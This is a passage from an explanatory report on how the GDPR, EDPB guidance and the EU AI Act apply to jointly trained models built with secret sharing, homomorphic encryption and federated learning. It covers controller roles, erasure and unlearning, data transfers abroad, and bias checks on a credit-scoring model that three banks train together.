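In September 2025 the Court of Justice accepted that coded data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. But it set aside the lower court's judgment, because the duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when an organisation collects them. The Single Resolution Board knew who had written the comments it collected, so it should have told them that Deloitte would receive their data. By the same reasoning, a hospital that plans to send secret shares of patient data to two outside servers has to tell its patients about the servers, even if neither server can learn anything from the shares.

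The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied the judgment in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). Under the draft, whether data are personal for an organisation depends on whether it processes them for itself or on another organisation's behalf. An agency that analyses a retailer's customer records for the retailer has to treat them as personal data if the retailer can identify the customers. A research institute that receives coded patient records and decides for itself what to do with them can rely on its own inability to identify anyone.

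In a secure multi-party computation (MPC) system such as SecureML, the operator of a computing server normally works for the data owners. Under the EDPB's draft, the shares it holds are then personal data, even though each share is a random number that would be equally likely for any patient. The operator needs a written contract with the hospitals, and must secure the shares and report breaches. The EDPB's reason is that a hospital could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing the work.

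Whether the shares are anonymous for an independent server operator depends on that operator's own means of identifying people. The EDPB also counts means that other parties control, such as decryption, if the operator is reasonably likely to benefit from them. For the shares to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant, though it need not be zero. A law against combining the shares normally counts as a barrier, but a contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures. The EDPB warns against relying on an organisation's lack of motive. So a promise not to collude, on which most secret-sharing systems depend, would not make the shares anonymous by itself. Separate owners, data centres and administrators would help more.

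For encrypted records, the assessment also has to include foreseeable advances in technology. The quantum algorithm of November 2026 doesn't threaten any encryption in use, but developments like it should prompt the holder of ciphertexts to repeat the assessment. A single secret share isn't vulnerable to such advances.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a paragraph to the definition of personal data, as the National Law Review explains. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person, even if somebody else could or a later recipient might be able to. Under the EDPB's draft, by contrast, if an organisation is likely to pass data to someone who can identify the people, the data are personal for both the organisation and the recipient. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to the EDPB, while the law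 was under negotiation.

In a joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, saying it went beyond the Court's judgments. The member states dropped it from their compromise text in May 2026 (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026) and agreed their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. Under an earlier version of those standards, described in a Council working paper, the EDPB would have to give an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. Talks can't start until the European Parliament has a position, and it had none on 25 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie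 re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). For now, the existing definition and the 2025 judgment still apply to joint training.

### Who is responsible

The GDPR assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, while a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. Organisations that make those decisions together are joint controllers. They must agree who does what, such as answering patients' requests, and make the essence of the agreement available to the people concerned. Whatever they agree, a patient can exercise her rights against any of them. If the processing causes damage, she can claim full compensation from any controller that bears some responsibility, and that controller can then recover the others' shares from them.

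Five hospitals that plan a model together are almost certainly joint controllers of the training, even if none of them sees another's records. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice found that an organisation with a Facebook fan page was a joint controller with Facebook, although the organisation received only anonymous statistics about its visitors. The EDPB cites that case in its anonymisation draft for the rule that a joint controller need not have access to the data. *Fashion ID* (2019) limits joint responsibility to the operations that the organisations decide on together, so Hospital A shares responsibility for the training but not for how Hospital C collected its records.

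The other participants' roles are harder to determine. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) leave the roles in building a training dataset to case-by-case analysis, and the same presumably applies to joint training. The table lists the most likely roles.

| Participant | Likely role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital that contributes records and helps plan the training | Joint controller | One partner alone decides what the model is for |
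| Outside firm that runs a computing server | Processor | The firm uses the data for its own purposes |
| Aggregator | Processor | It keeps updates to improve its own products |
| Key holder with no data of its own | Processor, if it decrypts by fixed rules | It decides for itself which results to release |
| Supplier of multiplication triples | Possibly none | It can see the differences that the servers publish |

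The key holder and the triple supplier are the most doubtful cases. A key holder that can veto any result has real power over the data, and a regulator might well regard it as a controller. A triple supplier sends out random numbers before any data arrive, and the EDPB's draft excludes organisations that have no access to the data and no meaningful connection to anyone who does. But the exclusion fits only if the servers hide the published differences from the supplier, which could otherwise use them to unmask the records. The EDPB (2026) reported that participants at a stakeholder event asked for clarification of the role of data trustees and trusted third parties, which suggests organisations already find this difficult in practice.

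### Whether the finished model is personal data

In December 2024, at the request of the Irish regulator, the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about people in the training set from the model itself, or obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. The developer has to consider every means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. To support a claim of anonymity, it also has to document how it selected the data, whether it used safeguards such as differential privacy, and how the model withstood tests such as membership inference and reconstruction.

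Encrypting the training does almost nothing to make the resulting model anonymous, because it protects only the input data. The average success rate of an attack may also be a poor guide, since a minority of records can be far more exposed than the rest. The EDPB's draft on anonymisation treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. If regulators apply the same standard to models, a hospital group would have to test how exposed its most unusual patients' records are, rather than rely on an average.

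The risk also depends on who has access to the model. A model that only the staff of five hospitals can query faces fewer attackers than one on the public internet. If the parties never decrypt the model, as Felid allows, nobody can examine its parameters without the key, and the remaining risk comes from its answers.

If the model does count as personal data, sharing a copy is a disclosure of patients' data, and patients' rights extend to it. If one hospital turns out to have had no legal basis for using its records, the consequences also depend on whether the model is anonymous. According to the Opinion, the earlier breach does not affect later use of an anonymous model. If the model is not anonymous, a regulator can order the developer to delete the unlawful data and, if that isn't enough, the whole dataset or the model. An organisation that uses a model trained by somebody else is expected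 to check whether the training was lawful. Hospitals can't check this from each other's encrypted data. They would need each other's consent forms, ethics approvals or other paperwork before training, because one partner's mistake could mean that they all lose the model.

### Sending pieces of data abroad

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area. In 2020 the Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for transfers to the United States. It also ruled that exporters who rely on standard contracts must check whether foreign authorities could obtain the data and, if so, add safeguards. The EDPB set out possible safeguards in Recommendations 01/2020, finalised in June 2021. One of them, "split or multi-party processing", has six conditions.

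1. The exporter splits the data so that nobody can interpret a piece or link it to a person without further information.
2. Each piece goes to a separate processor in a different jurisdiction.
3. If the processors compute together, for example with MPC, none of them learns anything new.
4. The protocol is secure against active adversaries, which is another name for malicious participants.
5. The exporter has analysed what the foreign authorities may already know and found that they could not link a piece to a person with it.
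6. There is no evidence that the authorities cooperate in a way that would give them all the pieces, and no country's authorities have the power to obtain them all.

Few of the systems described so far would meet all the conditions. SecureML, CrypTen, VeilTune and the cancer study fail the fourth because they assume honest-but-curious participants. Falcon and the stricter version of Arc protect against malicious computers, but Arc's estimate for fine-tuning BERT with that protection is for a local network, and the second condition requires servers in different countries. SecureML's slower test between the two American coasts would also fail the second condition, since both servers were in one country.

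The sixth condition also limits the choice of cloud firm. Since 2018, American law has let authorities demand data that American providers control, even when it is stored abroad. If the two servers ran in Frankfurt and Singapore but belonged to the same American cloud firm, one order could cover both shares.

Homomorphic encryption resembles another safeguard in the recommendations, which covers encrypted backups that the foreign firm only stores. That safeguard requires the exporter, or somebody it trusts in Europe or in a country with equivalent protection, to keep the keys. The encryption must also withstand attack by the foreign authorities for as long as the data need protection, which for a genome means several decades. With homomorphic encryption the firm also computes on the ciphertexts, but it learns no more than it would by storing them, so a regulator could reasonably accept the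 comparison. The argument is weaker if an American hospital holds a share of the key, though that share alone decrypts nothing as long as decryption needs every share.

Enclaves are a more doubtful safeguard. The EDPB could find no effective technical safeguard for cases where a cloud firm needs readable data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers of access. An enclave is meant to prevent such a firm from reading the data, but the firm has the physical access that the thousand-dollar attack requires.

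None of these safeguards covers the trained model. If five European hospitals and one American hospital train a model together, and the model counts as personal data, giving the American hospital a copy is a separate transfer of personal data.

### The Supervisor's advice on federated learning

In June 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the Spanish data protection agency published *Federated Learning*, a technical paper that the EDPS describes as factual and not as its policy position. The paper lists advantages of federated learning over pooling data. Organisations share less personal data, each can better prevent others from reusing its records, and a single breach is very unlikely to expose everyone's data. Federated learning also helps a hospital that must show its use of sensitive data is proportionate.

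The paper also rejects the assumption that updates are anonymous. The organisation in charge has to decide at the outset whether anyone could extract information about a person from the updates, and do the same for the finished model. The EDPS considers full reconstruction of the data complicated and possible only for a fraction of it, but still wants people informed of the risk. It recommends combining secure aggregation or MPC, enclaves and differential privacy with ordinary security, because attackers will look for the weakest participant.

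The EDPS paper's advice on data quality is harder to apply. Because the records are spread over several organisations, nobody can compare sources or check the whole set. The EDPS suggests that the server test whether adding one party's model improves the joint one, measure how far each party's parameters have moved, and look for outliers among the updates to detect poisoning. All three checks require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides, and the paper doesn't address the conflict. Zero-knowledge proofs, such as those in ACORN, can limit the size of a hidden update but can't show whether it improves the model, so in practice parties that hide their updates have to accept weaker checks on them.

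The EDPS also expects federated learning to strengthen accountability, because each organisation keeps control of its own records. It does so for the records, but it makes accountability for the training harder, because joint controllers are also answerable for training on data they can't inspect.

### A patient asks for erasure

Suppose Hospitals A to E have trained a model together. A patient of Hospital C withdraws her consent to the use of her records and asks for erasure. She can send the request to any of the five hospitals, which have one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. The law may require Hospital C to keep her medical file, so the dispute is about the copy used for training and the model. The GDPR also allows an exception for research if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, but the hospitals would have to justify using it.

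| Participant | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Hospital C | Find her record, delete it from the training data and leave it out of future training |
| Hospitals A, B, D and E | Pass on the request, since they can't find her record, and replace their copies of the model |
| Computing servers | Delete the shares that Hospital C points out, without knowing whose they are |
| Aggregator | Delete stored totals, but not pick out her influence on them |
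| Key holders | Refuse to decrypt anything more, or destroy their key shares |

Deleting the stored data is fairly easy. With two-server shares, the record can't be recovered once either server has actually deleted its share. In a three-server system like ABY3, any two servers can reconstruct the record, so two must delete their shares. In CKKS, one ciphertext may hold a value for each of thousands of patients, so Hospital C would encrypt the column again without the patient's value and ask the computing party to delete the old ciphertext. Destroying the shared key would also work, but it would make every other patient's ciphertexts unreadable.

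The model is harder. If it passes the test in Opinion 28/2024, it contains no personal data and the hospitals can leave it alone. Otherwise they have to remove her influence, which researchers call unlearning. For linear regression this can be exact. With a single field and no constant term, the best parameter is

θ = Σxy / Σx²,

where x is the field, y the correct answer, and each sum runs over all patients. Suppose the servers still hold shares of the two sums, 10,000 and 5,000, so θ is 2. The patient's values were x = 10 and y = 30. Hospital C splits 300 and 100 into shares, each server subtracts its pieces, and the new parameter is 9,700 / 4,900, or about 1.98. Nobody else has to enter any data again.

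Neural networks have no such formula, because each training step starts from the result of the one before, so a record that influences an early step affects all later ones. In federated learning, the hospitals can't simply subtract Hospital C's updates, because secure aggregation has hidden them from everyone else and the other hospitals' later updates depended on them. The reliable way to remove her record's influence is to train the model again without it.

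Retraining under encryption is slow and requires all five hospitals to enter their data again. The other four must therefore have kept theirs, although the GDPR bars them from keeping personal data longer than necessary. If each run took 4.2 weeks, like Arc's fine-tuning of BERT with protection against malicious computers, ten separate requests a year would occupy the servers for 42 weeks.

The hospitals could shorten retraining by dividing the patients in advance into ten groups, each with some patients from every hospital, then training one model per group and averaging the ten predictions. A request would then mean retraining one model, which takes about three days instead of 4.2 weeks. But each model would learn from only a tenth of the data, which is a serious loss for a rare disease, and every prediction would require running ten models.

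If the hospitals train the model with differential privacy and set the privacy parameter ε to 0.1, they could argue that the model contains nothing about an individual patient. The argument is much weaker at values around 8 or 10, which developers have used to keep fraud and image models accurate. The GDPR doesn't specify an acceptable value.

Erasure can also expose the person who asked for it. Anyone who knew the two sums before and after her removal could subtract to get 300 and 100, then work out her values, 30 and 10. Comparing an old and a new neural network would reveal her data less directly, but it raises the same problem as a drug company leaving MELLODDY. The hospitals can process several requests together within the time limit, so that a comparison reveals only the group's combined contribution.

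The hospitals can't use cryptography to recall copies of the model that they have already decrypted. The GDPR requires a controller to tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, so the hospitals need a list of everyone who received the model. If they kept the model encrypted or in shares, they could retire the old version by refusing to use it. Hospital C should also make a cryptographic commitment to its new dataset, so that auditors don't later mistake the erasure for a data swap.

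### Britain and Singapore

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, so its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks similar questions. *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a government article from the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, presents the regulator's perspective. It tells organisations to carry out an impact assessment and to consider whether an attacker could observe gradients, follow changes in the model, isolate one participant's update or manipulate the model. It also recommends adding other techniques, such as differential privacy to protect the output.

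The ICO has been more encouraging than the European regulators. Its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, which covers MPC, homomorphic encryption, enclaves and federated learning, recommended that organisations sharing large amounts of sensitive data consider using these technologies within five years. The ICO also has a more definite test for anonymity, which is whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. This means a competent person with access to public sources but normally without special skills or a willingness to commit crimes. The EDPB's draft also considers attacks by cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies. Secret shares held by two independent firms could therefore count as anonymous in Britain while their status remains doubtful in the EU.

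In 2022 Singapore's media and data protection authorities opened a sandbox, a supervised trial programme, for privacy-enhancing technologies. They match companies with suppliers, help to pay for pilots, and advise on how data protection law applies to each company's design. Mastercard used the programme to test fully homomorphic encryption for sharing information on financial crime between Singapore, the United States, India and Britain. Some European regulators also run sandboxes. Norway's, which applies the GDPR, worked with Finterai, a start-up that wanted banks to use federated learning against money laundering. But most organisations in the EU still have to assess shares, updates and finished models case by case, and learn whether the regulator agrees only after building the system.

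## The EU AI Act's duties on training data

The GDPR protects the people whose records are used to train a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that protect the people the model is used on, and several of these duties concern the training data.

Suppose Banks A, B and C train a model under MPC to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. No bank sees another's records, and each gets a copy of the finished model to use in its own lending. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, so whoever counts as the model's provider must meet many requirements.

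*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as a medical device built on a model that hospitals trained together. A scoring system that a bank puts into service before 2 December 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Retraining on newer records might not count as such a change, but adding a fourth bank's data with new fields more plausibly would.

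### What the Act requires of the data

The European Commission's text of Recital 69, one of the Act's explanatory notes, mentions ways to protect privacy that allow "training of AI systems without the transmission between parties or copying" of the raw data. This describes federated learning. MPC does send data out, but only in unreadable pieces, and the recital also accepts encryption. However, it accepts all these methods "without prejudice to the requirements on data governance", so the banks may hide their records from each other but must still meet those requirements.

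Under Article 10, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people on whom the provider intends to use the system and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also address where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are supposed to measure, what is missing, and whether they could lead to discrimination. Several data sets may meet the quality criteria in combination, which helps the three banks because none of them is likely to have customers who resemble the whole market.

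| Duty | What the banks can check under MPC | What somebody has to see or know |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether a field improves the predictions | Whether the field measures what its name suggests |
| Representativeness | Totals by age, region or income | Which groups matter for the loans on offer |
| Freedom from errors | Impossible values, duplicates, contradictions between banks | Values that are plausible but wrong |
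| Examination for bias | Error rates for each group | Why the rates differ, and what to change |
| Gaps in the data | Groups with few records | Why the records are missing |
| Documentation | Whether the data match a commitment | Origin, purpose and labelling of the records |

### Checks on hidden records

Suppose 18 per cent of loan applicants are under 30. Bank A has 2,000 people under 30 among its 100,000 records, Bank B has 27,000 among 90,000, and Bank C has 1,000 among 10,000. The computers add these up under MPC and reveal only the totals, 30,000 and 200,000. People under 30 make up 15 per cent of the combined records, which is close to their share of applicants, compared with 2 per cent of Bank A's records.

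But nine tenths of the young customers come from Bank B. If Bank B lends mainly to students at one university, the model will learn little about young people with jobs, and nobody can see this from the total. The computers could also test whether any bank supplies more than half of a group, but only if someone thinks to include that test.

Some errors are easier for banks to find together. A private match like the one in the cancer study could count the customers who borrow from both Bank A and Bank B and whose recorded dates of birth differ. The banks should release only the count, because a list of names would tell each bank who borrows from the other. Errors that produce plausible values are harder to find. If Bank C records monthly income where the others record annual income, a value of €3,000 passes a range check as a very low salary. Only a further test, such as comparing the banks'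 average incomes, would expose the mistake.

Checking for bias takes very little computation, because each bank has the finished model and can run it on its own past borrowers. Suppose the banks' combined counts show that the model would have refused 3,000 of the 60,000 men who repaid their loans (5 per cent) and 4,800 of the 40,000 women who did (12 per cent). Women who repaid would therefore have been more than twice as likely to be refused as men who repaid. The totals don't show why. The model may penalise career breaks, or one bank may have recorded couples' joint debts under the wife's name. To find out, analysts at each bank would have to read their own records and compare what they find.

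A problem with the banks' past lending decisions would be even harder to notice. A bank knows whether somebody repaid only if it gave that person a loan. If Bank C used to refuse all but the safest self-employed applicants, its records will suggest that self-employed people nearly always repay. A count under MPC would show that Bank C has few self-employed borrowers, but only its own staff could explain why.

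### Ethnic origin and other sensitive data

Sex and age are ordinary personal data. Ethnic origin, religion and health are special categories under the GDPR, which organisations may process only under a specific exception. The 2026 amendment moved the AI Act's exception for checking bias into a new Article 4a, which already applies, so the banks can start checking before the main duties begin. The data protection authorities recommended allowing this use of special-category data only where strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text keeps that limit.

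Article 4a favours "privacy-preserving measures", but it also forbids transmitting sensitive data to other parties or letting them access it. Read literally, this could rule out sending secret shares of customers' ethnic origin to the other banks' computers, even if nobody else gains access to the data. It is safer for each bank to check its own customers on its own premises and enter only group totals into the MPC. The totals for a small group at one bank could still identify people, so the banks should reveal only the combined figures.

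The banks must also delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Each bank should make a separate cryptographic commitment to those fields, because otherwise deleting them would make later audits of its remaining data fail.

### Letting somebody look at a sample

An independent reviewer could look for problems that nobody thought to test for, without the banks pooling their data. Each bank first commits to its records. The computers then jointly draw 100 record numbers at random, so a bank can't choose its cleanest files, and the reviewer reads those records at the bank. If 3 per cent of a bank's records contain a certain mistake, the chance that the sample misses it is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If only one record in 1,000 contains the mistake, the sample would miss it about nine times in ten.

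The reviewer sees a few hundred people's files instead of 200,000. Recital 67 of the Act supports this kind of arrangement, since it lets providers use certified third parties to verify their data governance and the integrity of their data sets. Under the same recital, the aim of complete and error-free data should not prevent the use of privacy-preserving techniques.

### Documents, logs and loan officers

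The technical documentation has to describe the training data, including their origin, main characteristics, labelling and cleaning. Each bank can write this for its own records, but a commitment to the data doesn't prove that the description is accurate. If Bank B writes that it counted a loan as defaulted after 90 days without payment but used 30, the commitment will still match the data.

The Act's logging duty is easier to meet, because it covers the system's operation, not its training. Each bank can record when it scored an applicant and which version of the model it used.

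Human oversight is also largely unaffected. The people who supervise the system have to understand its limits, interpret its scores and be able to overrule them. A loan officer doesn't need the training records for that, but does need to know that the model was trained on data from few self-employed borrowers at Bank C, so the instructions for use have to include this.

Harmonised standards would normally settle many of the details, because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. EU lawmakers gave the standards' delay as one reason for the 2026 amendment. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers which systems are high-risk, but that is hardly in doubt for personal credit scoring. The amended Act also requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying the data requirements and the rules on suppliers, which would be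 the natural place for advice on encrypted training.

American bank supervisors faced a similar difficulty with models that banks bought from outside firms. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance telling banks to obtain information about the data behind such a model and judge whether those data resembled their own business. If the seller kept details secret, banks were to rely more on benchmarks and on changing the inputs to see how the output changed. The three banks could test their model in the same way, but nobody can inspect all of its training data, as a seller usually can with its own model.

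### Who the provider is

Unlike the GDPR, which has a category for joint controllers, the AI Act has no category for joint providers. Article 3 defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. If each bank uses the joint model under its own name, the most natural reading is that all three are providers. Each would then have to declare that the system complies, including the parts that depend on the other two banks' data.

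The banks could instead set up a company that commissions the training and supplies the model to them. The company would be the provider, and the banks would be deployers (users), with lighter duties. This fits the view in *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, that giving one organisation primary responsibility before launch can avoid duplicated compliance work. But the company would have no records, so it would be answerable for data it had never seen.

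Article 25 partly addresses this problem by requiring a provider and any third party that supplies a model, tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The list doesn't mention data, so it is unclear whether a bank that only contributes records is covered. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes the rule as covering "input suppliers", and entering data into a joint training run could count as a service. The amendment also introduced fines for breaches by providers and other "operators". A bank that contributed data but never used the model would not be an operator under the Act, so it might not be fined.

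Responsibility can also move later. If Bank B retrains the company's model on its own customers' data in a way that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance, Bank B becomes the provider of the new version. The company then has to give Bank B the documentation, describe known weaknesses and allow access for testing, but it can't provide the other banks' records.

### When the supervisor asks for the data

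For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system before launch. The main external check is therefore the market surveillance authority, which for a bank's lending is normally its financial supervisor. Article 74 entitles the authority to full access to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its tasks require, including remotely through technical tools.

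If all three banks are providers, each must give the supervisor access to its own data, and the supervisor can combine them. If the joint company is the only provider, it has no data to share, so its contracts must oblige the banks to give the supervisor access. If Bank C is outside the EU and only supplies data, the supervisor may be able to reach its records only through the contract. If the banks are in three EU countries, each has its own supervisor, and the Act provides for joint investigations only when a system presents a serious risk in at least two countries.

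No single bank can hand over the whole dataset, but the banks' computers can together. If the computers kept their shares from the training, each can send them to the supervisor, who adds them up and reads the records. The banks still learn nothing about each other's customers. If the computers have deleted the shares, the banks have to enter the data again, as in an Arc audit. With homomorphic encryption, the key holders could convert the encrypted data to the supervisor's key, as FAMHE does with results for researchers.

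The supervisor would then hold a pooled database. If it needs only error rates for men and women, an audit under MPC would be enough, and the banks could argue that the law limits the supervisor's access to what is necessary. But if it suspects Bank B of inventing customers, it has to read Bank B's records, and the banks would have few grounds for refusing.

Under the amended Article 77, an equality body investigating discrimination requests material from the market surveillance authority, which obtains it from the bank if necessary. The equality body is entitled to information and documentation, but the article doesn't expressly mention data sets.

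### Whether encryption defeats oversight

A critic could argue that encrypted training satisfies Article 10 only formally, because the provider vouches for data it has never seen and has checked only for faults it anticipated. The provider also assesses its own compliance, so a mistake may go unnoticed until customers complain. By then a bank may have deleted its records, and the supervisor's right of access to the data would be of little use.

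The opposite argument is that, if bank secrecy and data protection law prevent pooling, the banks' alternative to MPC is to train three separate models, and Bank A's would have learned from very few people under 30. Under MPC, the banks can count groups, compare error rates and find contradictions across all 200,000 records, which they couldn't lawfully do by sharing the records unencrypted. Recital 68, which DATUREX GmbH reproduces, also treats access to high-quality data as necessary for developing and assessing high-risk systems.

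The disagreement depends largely on whether the parties could have pooled their data. If they couldn't, encryption doesn't prevent any inspection that would otherwise have happened, since each bank's staff can still read its own records. But three subsidiaries of one banking group might be able to pool their data lawfully. If they choose MPC instead, they give up a full inspection they could have done, so their supervisor would have reason to demand stronger checks, such as larger samples.
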